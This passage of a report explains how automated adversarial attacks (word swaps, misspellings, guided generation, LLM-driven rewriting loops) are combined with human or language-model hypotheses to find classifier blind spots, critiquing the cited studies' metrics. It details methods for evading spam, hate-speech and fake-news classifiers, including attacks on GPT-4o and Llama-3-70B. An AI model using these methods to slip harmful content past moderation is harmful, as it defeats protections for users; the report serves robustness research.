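# Combining automated adversarial attacks with hypotheses from models or people to find classifier blind spots

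## Blind spots, attacks and hypotheses explained

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Modern classifiers learn from labelled examples, and they output a confidence between 0 and 1 with each label. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, which consists of labelled examples that they keep out of training. A classifier can score well on the test set and still fail on almost every input of a particular kind, if the test set contains few or no examples of that kind. When the classifier is also confident on those inputs, its output shows no sign of the failure.

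Researchers search for such failures in two ways. They run automated attacks, which are programs that alter or generate inputs, guided by the outputs of the target classifier (the model under test), until the classifier makes a mistake. Or they ask a person or, more recently, a large language model to guess what the known errors have in common and where others may lie. A combined pipeline uses both methods in a loop, in which people or language models try to explain the errors found by attacks, then use their explanations to suggest new inputs to test.

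### High-confidence errors and blind spots

Suppose an input has true label y and the target classifier predicts the label y′ with confidence c. The prediction is a high-confidence error if y′ ≠ y and c ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold that the investigator fixes beforehand. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) also require that an input altered by an attack keep the true label of the original. They set τ to 0.65, the value Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) used in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. This threshold is fairly low, because with two labels whose confidences sum to 1, the predicted label always has a confidence of at least 0.5. A count of errors at τ = 0.65 therefore includes many that a count at 0.95 would leave out.

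Confident errors deserve separate attention because they usually escape human review. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes the usual routine, in which a person checks whether a photograph shows a cat only when the model's confidence is low.

A blind spot is a group of inputs that share a describable property and on which the target classifier is repeatedly and confidently wrong. In an example from Lakkaraju and colleagues, a developer trains a cat-and-dog classifier on photographs of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two classes perfectly in these photographs, so the classifier can learn colour and ignore noses and whiskers. If it does, it will label white dogs as cats with high confidence.

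The idea assumes that confident errors cluster. To check this, Lakkaraju and colleagues sorted inputs into groups with similar features and confidences, then measured the entropy of the high-confidence errors across the groups, which is low when a few groups hold most of the errors. Entropy was 32 to 37% lower than when they shuffled the same inputs among groups of the same sizes. In three of their four datasets, though, they had removed whole subgroups from the training data, which created some of the clustering. In the fourth, which is the better test, they trained the classifier on reviews of electronics and applied it to reviews of books.

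Several other kinds of failure look like blind spots but call for different remedies. The simplest is a random error. If the cat-and-dog classifier mislabels one black dog at confidence 0.9 and gets the next two hundred right, it has made a high-confidence error but has no blind spot for black dogs. Collecting many such errors does not reveal a blind spot either. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, note that a random sample of misclassified images has a very high error rate but may fit no single description. They also warn that working backwards from errors can mislead. If a classifier is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people, a tool that returns only the other 10% gives the impression that the classifier fails on all such pictures. Claiming a blind spot therefore requires examining inputs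 with the property in general, including those the classifier gets right.

Ambiguous labels are a different problem. A photograph of a dog and a cat on the same sofa has no single correct label y, so we cannot check whether y′ ≠ y, however confident the classifier is.

Poor calibration is easy to confuse with having blind spots. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 90% of its predictions at confidence 0.9 are right. A classifier that gets only 70% of them right is poorly calibrated, but it has no blind spot if its errors are spread evenly over every kind of photograph. Lippmann and colleagues write that a model with blind spots is poorly calibrated. That is true inside the blind spot, but an overall calibration test can miss it. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 photographs, all at confidence 0.9, and gets all 100 white dogs wrong and the other 900 photographs right. Its calibration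 over the whole set is still perfect.

An error slice is a describable subset of the data on which the error rate is well above average, regardless of the classifier's confidence. If the classifier errs on 30% of photographs taken at night and on 4% overall, night photographs form an error slice. If its confidence on them is around 0.55, they are not a blind spot, and a rule that sends low-confidence cases to a person would catch most of the errors. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that does poorly at spotting toxic comments about one demographic group. The literature uses these terms loosely. Plumb and colleagues define a "blindspot" as a coherent set of images on which the classifier performs significantly worse than on the rest, with no mention of confidence. That is an error slice by the definitions above,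 so results about "blindspots" in image classification may not hold for confident errors.

### The origin of "unknown unknowns"

Many of the papers call a classifier's high-confidence errors "unknown unknowns". In their 2011 workshop paper *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost took the phrase from a remark by Donald Rumsfeld and applied it to classifiers. A "known unknown", by contrast, is a case on which the model has low confidence, so its operators know to distrust it.

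Their example is a firm that screens web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can keep their brands away from it. Hate speech makes up less than 0.1% of pages. If the classifier errs on 5% of each class, an inspector who samples pages at random must read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that the classifier missed, and about 1,000 of the pages read will be harmless ones it wrongly flagged. Sampling the pages on which the classifier is least certain finds more errors, but only known unknowns.

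Attenberg and colleagues therefore paid online workers to submit pages that would fool the classifier, with a bonus of up to 50 cents that rose with its confidence in the wrong answer. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier labeled the page harmless with 100% confidence. To test whether the errors were isolated, the researchers trained a new model on the submitted cases alone. It learned to distinguish hateful from harmless pages among them fairly well, which suggests that the errors followed patterns. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because workers who found one kind of page that paid had an incentive to submit more like it, which would also create patterns in the collection.

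Lakkaraju and colleagues had an algorithm do the search. It groups the inputs and uses a limited number of human labels on the groups where it keeps finding confident errors. Both studies looked for errors in existing pages, texts and pictures, without altering them.

### How an automated attack works

An attack makes new inputs. Two attacks on text classifiers recur in research on combined pipelines. Both require only sending texts to the target classifier and reading the labels and confidences it returns.

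*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which takes a text with a known label and replaces words in it with synonyms.

1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the confidence in the original label falls. For word i the importance score is F(X) − F(X without word i), where F is the confidence in the original label. If the deletion flips the label, the program adds the rise in the new label's confidence to the score. It sorts the words by score and drops function words such as "the" and "when".
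2. For the highest-ranked word it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together.
3. It keeps only candidates with the same part of speech. It then puts each one into the sentence and discards it if a separate model, which scores how alike two sentences are, finds that the meaning has moved too far.
4. It sends the surviving versions to the target classifier. If any of them flips the label, it picks the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the swap that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word.

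This example run uses the sentence "The acting is haphazard and the plot dull", which a film-review classifier correctly labels negative. All the confidence scores are invented.

| Version sent to the classifier | Confidence in "negative" (invented) |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.94 |
| Without "acting" | 0.93 |
| Without "haphazard" | 0.72 |
| Without "plot" | 0.92 |
| Without "dull" | 0.61 |
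| "dull" becomes "boring" | 0.95 |
| "dull" becomes "drab" | 0.70 |
| "drab" kept, "haphazard" becomes "thoughtless" | 0.41 |
| "drab" kept, "haphazard" becomes "random" | 0.28 |

"Dull" has the highest importance score, 0.94 − 0.61 = 0.33, so the program tries to replace it first. The noun "dullness" fails the part-of-speech check, and "blunt", a synonym for another sense of the word, fails the check on meaning. Neither "boring" nor "drab" flips the label, but "drab" lowers the confidence more, so the program keeps it and moves on to "haphazard". Now two candidate replacements flip the label to positive. Suppose "thoughtless" is closer in meaning, so the program picks it. The attack ends with "The acting is thoughtless and the plot drab", which the classifier labels positive at 0.59.

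TextFooler counts this as a success, but it is not a high-confidence error at τ = 0.65. "Random" would have produced one, with a confidence of 0.72, but TextFooler did not choose it because it selects for similarity of meaning. Getting only high-confidence errors from TextFooler therefore requires filtering its output.

Jin and colleagues ran the attack on BERT, a widely used language model that they had trained to classify sentences from film reviews. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. On average, the attack changed one word in six and used 166 queries per sentence. When they altered the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%, so the ranking in step 1 accounts for much of the drop.

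*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduces DeepWordBug, which misspells words, whereas TextFooler replaces them. DeepWordBug first scores every token (a word, or a single character if the classifier reads characters) with one of four functions. The first replaces the token with a placeholder meaning "unknown word" and measures how far the classifier's score falls. The second compares the classifier's score for the text up to and including the token with its score for the text before the token. The third compares its score for the text from the token onward with its score for the text after the token. The fourth is a weighted sum of the second and third.

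The program then edits the highest-scoring tokens. It swaps two neighbouring letters, substitutes a letter, deletes one or inserts one, so that "Team" becomes "Taem", "Texm", "Tem" or "Tezam". It works down the ranking until it reaches a limit on edit distance, the number of single-character changes between two texts. As published, the algorithm does not check between edits whether the label has flipped, so it may keep altering words after the flip. This makes it harder to tell which edit mattered.

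Misspellings work because a classifier that reads whole words looks each one up in a finite dictionary. It treats "Taem" as an unknown word and loses whatever "Team" contributed, while a human reader hardly slows down. With up to 30 one-letter edits per text, Gao and colleagues cut one such classifier's accuracy on news topics from 90.5% to 24.8%. Those news items average about 41 words, so 30 edits can garble most of the text, and the drop is weaker evidence about small changes than it first appears. In an average email from their spam dataset, 30 edits amount to only about 16% of the words.

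### Label preservation and attack success rate

When an input is altered, a changed prediction is an error only if the input's true label has stayed the same. This requirement is called label preservation. Jin and colleagues give an example from textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The sentence "a kid with red hat is running" entails that a kid is running. If "kid" is replaced with "girl" in the second sentence, it no longer follows, because the kid may be a boy, so a classifier that changes its answer is correct.

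TextFooler's similarity checks reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Jin and colleagues asked people to label a shuffled mix of original and altered sentences, with 100 altered sentences per task. The labels for the original and altered versions matched for 92% of film-review sentences and 85% of entailment pairs. Some of the mismatches are probably ordinary inconsistency between judges, so the share of altered sentences whose true label changed may be lower than 8% and 15%. That share is still large enough to matter to anyone who trains on the altered sentences with their original labels.

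DeepWordBug does not check whether its edits preserve a text's meaning. Gao and colleagues assume that people can read through typing errors and that an edit is unlikely to turn one real word into another, since there are about eight billion strings of seven letters and perhaps 50,000 words in a dictionary. A short word is more likely to become another real word, and it can determine the label by itself, as when one substitution turns "not good" into "now good".

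The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack makes the target classifier err. This definition leaves open whether to count inputs that the classifier already got wrong before the attack. Jin and colleagues report a success rate of 95.8% against an entailment classifier whose accuracy fell from 84.3% to 3.5%. Those figures are consistent only if the rate is the 80.8-point drop divided by the original 84.3, which excludes inputs the classifier already got wrong. If they had counted every wrong answer after the attack, the rate would have been 96.5%. The difference is small here but grows when the classifier is less accurate before the attack.

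The other choice is whether to count cases in which the true label changed as successes, which can change the success rate much more. An attack that doesn't have to preserve meaning could reach a rate near 100% by rewriting every negative review as a positive one. A success rate therefore means little without a measure of how often the attack preserves the true label.

### What makes a hypothesis testable

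In this field, a hypothesis is a testable statement that the target classifier will misclassify inputs with a specific property in a specific way. An example is "The classifier will label sarcastic negative reviews positive, with confidence of at least 0.65." A tester can identify the reviews it covers without looking at the classifier's output, and the prediction could turn out to be false. "The classifier struggles with sarcasm" is too vague because it doesn't specify which wrong label to expect.

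Some hypotheses are rules that a program can run. Lakkaraju and colleagues describe each of their groups by a list of conditions on features, for instance that certain words are present and others absent. A computer can apply such a rule to a million inputs and return every match. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* instead proposes learning readable rules that approximate how the model reaches its confident predictions, and then challenging online workers with them. A runnable rule can only use features the computer already extracts, so no list of words can capture a pattern like "praises the actors in order to damn the script".

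A hypothesis can instead be a description in ordinary language, from which a person or a language model can write new examples. The test is to write, say, 50 reviews that fit the description, run the classifier on them and compare the rate of high-confidence errors with the rate on similar reviews that lack the property. Because ordinary language can be vague, two writers may produce quite different reviews from the same description. The hypothesis may describe what the known errors have in common, which Lippmann and colleagues call abstraction, or propose a different blind spot that nobody has yet observed, which they call extrapolation.

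Zhang and colleagues give a small example of forming a hypothesis from one error. They asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, and it wrongly answered Montreal. They suggest the model may assume that colder places are further north. They then asked whether a person moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south, and the model answered "South", which is also wrong, as the hypothesis predicted. Both errors fit the hypothesis, but Ulaanbaatar and Paris are within about one degree of latitude of each other, so difficulty with near-ties would explain the second error equally well. Separating the two explanations would require pairs of cities that are far apart in latitude and in which the more northern city is warmer.

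### What each method lacks alone

An attack returns an instance without explaining why the classifier failed on it. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) observed in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* that altered inputs do expose blind spots but are often unnatural, unlike the inputs a classifier receives in use, and give little insight into why the decision changed or how to prevent it. In the invented run above, the label flipped when "thoughtless" replaced "haphazard", after "drab" had already replaced "dull". The classifier may mishandle the word "thoughtless", criticism in uncommon words generally, or the combination of two weakened adjectives. The attack's output is compatible with all three explanations, and each predicts errors on different reviews.

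Attacks also stay close to the inputs they start from. TextFooler changes a few words of an existing text, and DeepWordBug changes letters. If no text in the starting collection is sarcastic, neither program will produce a sarcastic one, so both will miss a blind spot for sarcasm no matter how many queries the investigator runs.

A hypothesis can point to kinds of inputs that nobody has tried, but it may be false. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) reports how well people could interpret the output of slice discovery tools, which sort a classifier's errors into groups of similar images. People could often find a description that matched most of the images in a group, but the classifier did not underperform on all images that fitted the description. Different people also formed different hypotheses from the same group.

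Explanations of single errors are at least as vulnerable to this problem. Lippmann and colleagues show a real film review in which swapping "haphazard" for "thoughtless" led the classifier to make a high-confidence error, along with two explanations of it. A human participant wrote that haphazardness can be deliberate, while thoughtlessness suggests an unwillingness to try. GPT-3.5, the language model in the study, proposed that the new adjective changes how the director's skill comes across. Both explanations describe how a reader might take the two words, but the classifier may have responded to something no reader would notice, such as how often each word occurred in the negative reviews in its training data.

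## Ways to join an attack to a hypothesis

Combined pipelines differ mainly in whether the attack or the hypothesis comes first. When the attack comes first, every hypothesis starts from an error that occurred, but the hypotheses can only describe the kinds of error the attack can produce. Starting with a hypothesis lets the search begin far from any known error, though a wrong guess wastes queries. Some recent pipelines alternate between the two, using an explanation of each attack's result to guide the next attack.

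### Attack first: replacement rules from paraphrases

In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) describe a five-step pipeline whose hypotheses are search-and-replace rules, such as "replace *movie* with *film*". The hypothesis is that the replacement keeps the meaning of a sentence but changes the target classifier's answer on many sentences. They tested the pipeline with users on two classifiers, one that labels film reviews as positive or negative and one that answers questions about photographs by picking one of four options.

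1. A program attacks single sentences with paraphrases. It translates a sentence into Portuguese and French and back into English, which produces many rewordings, and sends these to the target until one changes the answer. To check meaning, it computes S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x)), where P(x′|x) is the probability that the translation models assign to x′ as a paraphrase of x. Dividing by P(x|x), the probability of getting the same sentence back, makes scores comparable between sentences. A rewording counts as equivalent if S is above a threshold, which the researchers chose to match crowdworkers' judgments.
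2. The program turns each successful change into candidate rules. If "What color is it?" gets the right answer and "Which color is it?" does not, the simplest rule is *What → Which*. The program also proposes rules that include the neighbouring word (*What color → Which color*) and rules that put a part of speech in place of a word (*What NOUN → Which NOUN*).
3. It discards any rule that keeps the meaning in fewer than about 90% of the sentences it alters. *What → Which* fails here, because it also produces "Which is he doing?"
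4. It picks a small set of rules R that makes Σₓ maxᵣ S(x, r(x)) · A(x, r) as large as possible, where A is 1 if rule r changes the target's answer on x while keeping the meaning, and 0 otherwise. Because of the maximum, each sentence counts once, however many rules flip it, so a rule that only repeats another rule's finds adds nothing. Finding the best set exactly is too slow, but adding the most useful remaining rule each time guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.
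5. A person reads the rules and rejects those that change the meaning.

Some of the rules are trivial. Changing "color" to "colour" flipped 2.2% of the photograph model's correct answers, and *What NOUN → Which NOUN* flipped 3.9%. The second rule probably works because every training question began with "what", "where", "when", "who", "why" or "how". In film reviews, changing "is" to "was" flipped 4% of the correct labels.

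These percentages are shares of all correct answers, including answers for sentences the rule doesn't change. To show a blind spot, we would need the failure rate among the sentences a rule changes. We would also need the confidence of the wrong answers, since Ribeiro and colleagues count any changed answer as a mistake. The rules also generalize from errors already found, and they specify the edit that triggers an error, which is not always its cause.

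In the main user study, 26 people who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or language processing first looked for rules themselves. They could try as many as they liked and submit up to ten, and they saw immediately how many mistakes each rule caused. They then reviewed 20 machine-made rules per task and accepted those that kept the meaning, but only the first ten they accepted counted.

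| Average per participant | Photograph questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers flipped by their own rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Correct answers flipped by machine rules they accepted | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers flipped by both sets together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent reviewing machine rules | 10.1 | 5.4 |
| Machine rules accepted, out of 20 | 8.7 | 17.3 |

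The machine rules caused three to five times as many mistakes as the participants' own and took less of the participants' time. That time excludes the computer's work, though, and the participants reviewed the machine rules after practising on the same task. The two sets also overlapped. On photograph questions, the flip rate was 3.0% for the participants' rules and 14.2% for the machine rules. The combined rate was 15.7%, compared with 17.2% if there had been no overlap, so the machine rules caught about half of the flips that the participants' rules found.

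The study compares people working alone with an attack whose rules people review. It does not test the attack alone, because unreviewed rules may not preserve meaning. The high rejection rate for photograph questions suggests that the review was necessary. But people in this pipeline only reviewed rules and had no chance to use one as the starting point for a better guess.

A smaller experiment on single sentences does separate the contributions of people and program. Ribeiro and colleagues gave crowdworkers 100 correctly classified examples per task. Three workers took each example, and each had ten attempts to write a version that kept the meaning but changed the classifier's answer. They succeeded in 34% of cases on questions about photographs and 25% on film reviews. The program's top-scoring paraphrase did about as well, at 36% and 26%. When workers instead chose the closest match from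 the program's five best paraphrases, success rose to 45% and 33%. People were better than the program at judging meaning, and with its paraphrases to choose from they didn't have to invent the changes themselves.

The workers and the program also found different kinds of changes. In film reviews, the workers' successful versions differed from the originals by 43 characters on average, and the program's by 9. Workers rearranged whole sentences or mentioned something visible in the photograph, which back-translation rarely or never does. An attack-first pipeline with this attack would therefore produce no rule about sentence structure, even if the target had a serious weakness there.

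The researchers then tried to repair both models. They took the rules that at least 20 of the 26 participants had accepted, applied them to the training data, and retrained the models on the original and altered copies. On sentences altered by these rules, the error rate fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for photograph questions and from 12.6% to 3.4% for film reviews, with little change in accuracy on ordinary inputs. Since they trained and tested with the same rules, the experiment shows that retraining can fix known faults, but not whether it made the models more robust to anything else.

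### Hypothesis first: ToxiGen

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) began with a suspicion from earlier research on toxicity classifiers, which label text as hateful or harmless. Hateful posts often mention minority groups, so a classifier may learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of hate. It would then flag harmless sentences that name a group and miss hostile sentences that contain no slurs or swearing, and both hypotheses can be tested.

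To produce such text, the researchers built two collections of example sentences for each of 13 groups, one harmless and one hostile. They took the first examples from news articles, blogs and forums, had the language model GPT-3 write more, and kept the best. For every new sentence, a program gives GPT-3 a list of five random examples from one collection to continue. The examples determine the group, style and intended label. The target classifier is not yet used at this stage.

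The attack, ALICE, comes in while GPT-3 is choosing words. The program keeps the ten most promising unfinished sentences and extends them word by word. It ranks each possible next word by

λ_L · log p_LM + λ_C · log p_CLF

where p_LM is the probability that GPT-3 assigns to the word, and p_CLF is the probability that the target classifier assigns to the wrong label once the word is added. For a sentence that should be hostile, the wrong label is "harmless", and for one that should be harmless, it is "toxic". Both weights were 0.5. The hypothesis thus settles what the sentence is about, and the attack picks the wording most likely to produce an error.

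To see what the attack adds, Hartvigsen and colleagues had GPT-3 complete each of 125 prompts once with ALICE and once without it. The target was HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language. Of the sentences written with ALICE, 26.4% (33) fooled the classifier, compared with 16.8% (21) of those written without it. A standard test that treats the sentences as independent gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the evidence for a difference is suggestive at best.

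Label preservation is a bigger problem. When GPT-3 generated sentences from hostile prompts without ALICE, annotators judged 67.7% of them to be toxic, compared with only 40.3% when ALICE steered it. This is a risk of the design, because the attack rewards any wording that HateBERT classifies as harmless, including wording that really is harmless. The published description leaves open whether a sentence counts as fooling HateBERT when HateBERT's label differs from the annotators' label or from the intended one. If the intended label is used, some of the 33 successes are harmless sentences that HateBERT labelled correctly.

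A larger check, on 8,960 sentences drawn at random from the dataset, gave the opposite result. Annotators found 66.9% of the ALICE sentences from hostile prompts toxic, against 57.9% of the ordinary ones. HateBERT missed 59.0% of the toxic ALICE sentences and 26.9% of the toxic ordinary ones, a much wider gap than in the first test. But the two groups came from different prompts, which could account for some of the difference. The first comparison matched the prompts, though only 62 of them were hostile. It remains unclear whether the attack changes true labels, but with either method about a third or more of the sentences meant to be toxic were not.

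That matters for retraining, because the researchers treated the intended labels as correct. They retrained HateBERT on ALICE text and, separately, on the same amount of ordinary GPT-3 text, then tested each version on three collections of human-written posts. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic text as more toxic than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. HateBERT scored 0.60, 0.60 and 0.47 before retraining, 0.66, 0.60 and 0.54 after retraining on ALICE text, and 0.65, 0.61 and 0.59 after retraining on ordinary GPT-3 text. For a second classifier, ToxDectRoBERTa, ALICE text gave scores 0.01 to 0.03 higher than ordinary text did.

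Most of the improvement on human-written posts therefore came from the hypothesis, through the example sentences, and the attack added little. Using both kinds of text raised HateBERT to 0.71, 0.67 and 0.66, its best result. But the combined set was twice as large, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from mixing the methods and how much from more data.

### Alternating between explanation and attack

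In ToxiGen the hypothesis stays fixed while the attack runs, but *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) revises it after every failed attempt. It attacks two large language models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, used to detect spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. The attacker sees only the label the target returns.

The full version of their attack, Dynamic Deceptor, uses one language model in four roles. Given a text and the target's correct label, the model first explains why the text got that label. It then turns the explanation into instructions for revising the text, carries them out, and scores how close the revision is to the original in meaning, from 1 to 10. If the target's label doesn't change, or the similarity is too low, the loop starts again with an explanation of the failure, for up to eight rounds.

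Each explanation is a small hypothesis about one text. The loop never tests that hypothesis on other texts, and it starts over with each new text. The language model also explains the label from the text alone, without information about how the target classifier reached it, so a successful revision does not confirm the explanation.

The simpler version, Static Deceptor, leaves out the first two roles, which helps to measure what the explanations contribute. The model that revises the text receives only feedback on whether the last attempt changed the label and kept the meaning.

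| Attack success rate | With explanations, GPT-4o | Without, GPT-4o | With explanations, Llama-3-70B | Without, Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| Fake news | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |

Explanations raised the success rate in six of the ten comparisons, made no difference in two and lowered it in two. The two decreases, both on spam with Llama, are hard to interpret. Sultana and colleagues found that many of the simpler attack's revisions in those cases were short fragments of the original message, which Llama still scored as similar to it.

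The explanations were also expensive. With GPT-4o, an attack cost 7 cents per text on average with explanations and 1.5 cents without. On SMS spam, where explanations helped most, dividing these averages by the success rates gives about 14 cents per success with explanations and 6 cents without. Explanations would be worth paying for if they uncovered failures that the cheaper attack could not find, but the different methods' successful attacks overlapped substantially.

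The high success rates on hate speech and toxic comments probably overstate how often the target classifier was wrong, because a classifier is right to stop calling a text hateful once the hateful part is gone. The researchers read the revised texts and noticed that many had become less aggressive. In their published examples, an insulting tweet loses the insult and an abusive comment loses the swearing. In a fake-news example, the claim that a congressman was responsible for a federal loan guarantee becomes the claim that he supported it, which could be true even if the original claim is false.

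The same problem affects their transfer test, in which they sent the successful texts to other classifiers. All of the revised hate speech passed, which they take as evidence that the attack exploits weaknesses the classifiers share. But text that is no longer hateful would also pass. The spam results are more believable, although there too the revisions often replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders.

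*Dive into Ambiguity* (Wang, Huang and two colleagues, June 2026) describes a loop in which explanations carry over from one attack to another. The targets are language models that answer commonsense questions, which are not classifiers in this report's sense. An error is a wrong answer to a reworded question. The basic search produces five rewordings at each step, ranks them by measures such as edit distance and the distance between the model's answer and a chosen wrong answer, and continues from the most promising.

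In a second loop, a language model reads a batch of rewordings that caused errors and proposes mechanisms, such as presupposition (treating something unstated as a fact) or needless elaboration. The program drops rare mechanisms, merges overlapping ones and looks for new ones to explain the remaining cases, until the list stops changing much. For some mechanisms, it also builds a rule that a computer can check, such as whether a certain pattern occurs or whether the share of punctuation exceeds a threshold. It sets each threshold to match the language model's labels as closely as possible. A close match shows that the label is consistent, but it doesn't show that the mechanism causes errors.

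Finally, the program adds the name of a mechanism to the instructions for the next search. After 20 attempts, the search had produced an error on 28.9% of questions when it had no hint and on 62.9% when it had one mechanism as a hint. With five mechanisms, the figure was 31.8%, and with ten it was 43.4%. Wang and Huang suggest that several hints interfere with each other, but if so, ten should have done worse than five.

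The size of these gains also can't support their inference that about half of the mechanisms are valid. A mechanism given as a hint may help because it describes a real weakness, or only because it makes the search try bolder and more varied changes. Adding random mechanisms in the same way would distinguish between these explanations. Also, if the program learned the mechanisms from successes on the same questions it was later tested on, some of the improvement comes from reusing rewordings that had already worked.

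### How much a correct guess can save

The argument that hypotheses speed up the search can be written as a simple model. The model and its numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

Suppose an undirected search hits a blind spot with probability p on each query. It needs 1/p queries on average to get its first hit. A guided search takes one hypothesis at a time and spends m queries on it. The hypothesis is right with probability w, and if it is right, each query hits with probability q. All m queries miss with probability (1 − q)^m, so a hypothesis leads to at least one hit with probability w(1 − (1 − q)^m). On average the search must go through one divided by that number of hypotheses, at m queries each:

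expected queries = m / (w(1 − (1 − q)^m))

Let p be 0.001, so that the undirected search takes 1,000 queries. Let m = 20, q = 0.2 and w = 0.1. If the hypothesis is right, 20 queries will almost always expose a blind spot, since the chance that they all miss is 0.8^20, or about 0.012. The guided search then takes 20 / (0.1 × 0.988), or about 202 queries, even though nine out of ten hypotheses are wrong. The two searches take the same number of queries when w is about 0.02, or one correct hypothesis in 50.

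The model slightly understates the efficiency of the guided search because it assumes that tests of a wrong hypothesis never find anything. Such tests might find some other blind spot. If they do so at the undirected rate of 0.001, the average falls to about 171 queries, and even a useless stream of hypotheses requires hardly more queries than having none.

However, the model leaves out the work of producing hypotheses, so the best strategy under it is to test each one with a single query and move on, which takes only 50 queries on average. In practice, somebody has to write each hypothesis and produce inputs that fit it. If that work is equivalent to c queries, m in the numerator becomes m + c. With m = 20, the advantage over the undirected search disappears when c reaches about 79. It also makes sense to use more than one query on a hypothesis that looks right, because a single error does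 not establish a blind spot.

The total cost of an attack can be large. In *From Insight to Exploit*, adding explanations made each attack nearly five times as expensive. Wang and Huang report success per attempt, but 20 attempts against the GPT models took roughly 450 to 540 calls to language models, depending on how aggressively the program reworded the questions. A comparison that counts only queries to the target would miss nearly all of this expense.

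Another assumption is that the hypotheses are independent, each with a 10% chance of being right. Ten such hypotheses would include at least one correct one 65% of the time, but if they are ten versions of the same idea, the chance stays close to 10%. Language models tend to repeat themselves in loops like these. Wang and Huang measured the spread of the rewordings at each step and found that it shrank as the search went on. Their measure, γ, is the average distance of the rewordings from their centre in a space where similar sentences lie close together.

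They also offer a proof that γₜ₊₁ ≤ Lγₜ + Kδ, where L is less than 1 and Kδ limits the effect of small random changes. The proof assumes that each step shrinks the distances by the factor L, so it adds little to the measurement. The measurement covers rewordings, and hypotheses might behave differently, but anyone who relies on one language model for hypotheses should check how many distinct ideas it has produced.

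The formula also counts queries only up to the first hit, while a developer usually wants to find as many different blind spots as possible. Suppose there are ten, all equally easy to hit, and p is still 0.001 in total. An undirected search finds one of them after 1,000 queries but needs about 29,300 to find all ten, because most of its later hits are repeats. Guided searches also produce repeats if the hypotheses keep returning to a weakness that has already worked. The replacement rules avoid this, at least within the data at hand, because their selection step counts each flipped sentence only once. An attack success rate includes repeats, so it can rise a long way while the number of known blind spots stays at one.

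Finally, a hit doesn't count if the input's true label has changed. The effect on the search depends on whether these label changes are spread evenly over the hypotheses or concentrated in some of them. Suppose that only 40% of hits keep their label, roughly the share of toxic sentences that ALICE produced from hostile prompts in the matched test. If the changes are spread evenly, q falls from 0.2 to 0.08, but the number of queries needed rises only from 202 to about 247, because a correct hypothesis is still tried 20 times. Some hypotheses, however, such as "The classifier will miss this comment if the insults are gone", produce invalid hits every time. If 60% of the apparently correct hypotheses are like this, w falls to 0.04 and the search needs about 506 queries, and someone also has to spend time reading the hits to notice the problem.

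Using an undirected search as the baseline also makes the guided search look better than it should, because real attacks are guided too. TextFooler averages 166 queries per film-review sentence, or about 190 per success. Each success is a single error, and many may come from the same blind spot, so this number is not directly comparable with 202. But a pipeline that adds hypotheses to an attack like TextFooler has to improve on that attack's results with the same total resources, which is much harder than beating random guessing.

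## An experiment that turns attack results into hypotheses and training data

Hypotheses about errors can also guide the writing of new training data. Lippmann and colleagues attacked two classifiers, then had either GPT-3.5 or crowdworkers explain the high-confidence errors and write new examples based on their explanations. When they retrained the classifiers with these examples and attacked them again, high-confidence errors fell by roughly a fifth. But their other measurements suggest that the attacks still fooled the retrained classifiers almost as often, and that the main change was lower confidence in the wrong answers.

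### From one attacked review to new examples

The procedure has five steps. The example is the film review mentioned earlier, in which an attack replaced "haphazard" with "thoughtless".

1. **Attack.** TextFooler, which replaces words, or DeepWordBug, which misspells them, alters texts from a validation set, which consists of labelled examples outside both the training set and the test set. The researchers keep the altered texts that the classifier gets wrong with a confidence of at least 0.65. One is a complaint about a film that uses stock footage in a "thoughtless" manner.
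2. **Abstraction.** A person or GPT-3.5 sees the original and altered texts side by side and suggests what pattern caused the error. The instructions mention meaning, syntax and specific words as possibilities. GPT-3.5 blamed the replacement of specific adjectives.
3. **Extrapolation.** The person or model sees the same pair again, along with an abstraction hypothesis, and suggests a different pattern that could also cause an error. One person suggested that replacing "bad" with "evil" might do so. GPT-3.5 suggested the word "hypocrite", since readers may disagree about whether it fits the person described.
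4. **Writing.** For each hypothesis, the person or model writes a new text and gives it a label. GPT-3.5 turned its adjective hypothesis into a review of an invented film, *Skyward Dreams*, whose stock footage "feels thoughtless". A person turned the other hypothesis into a complaint that a film's computer effects were "straight up evil".
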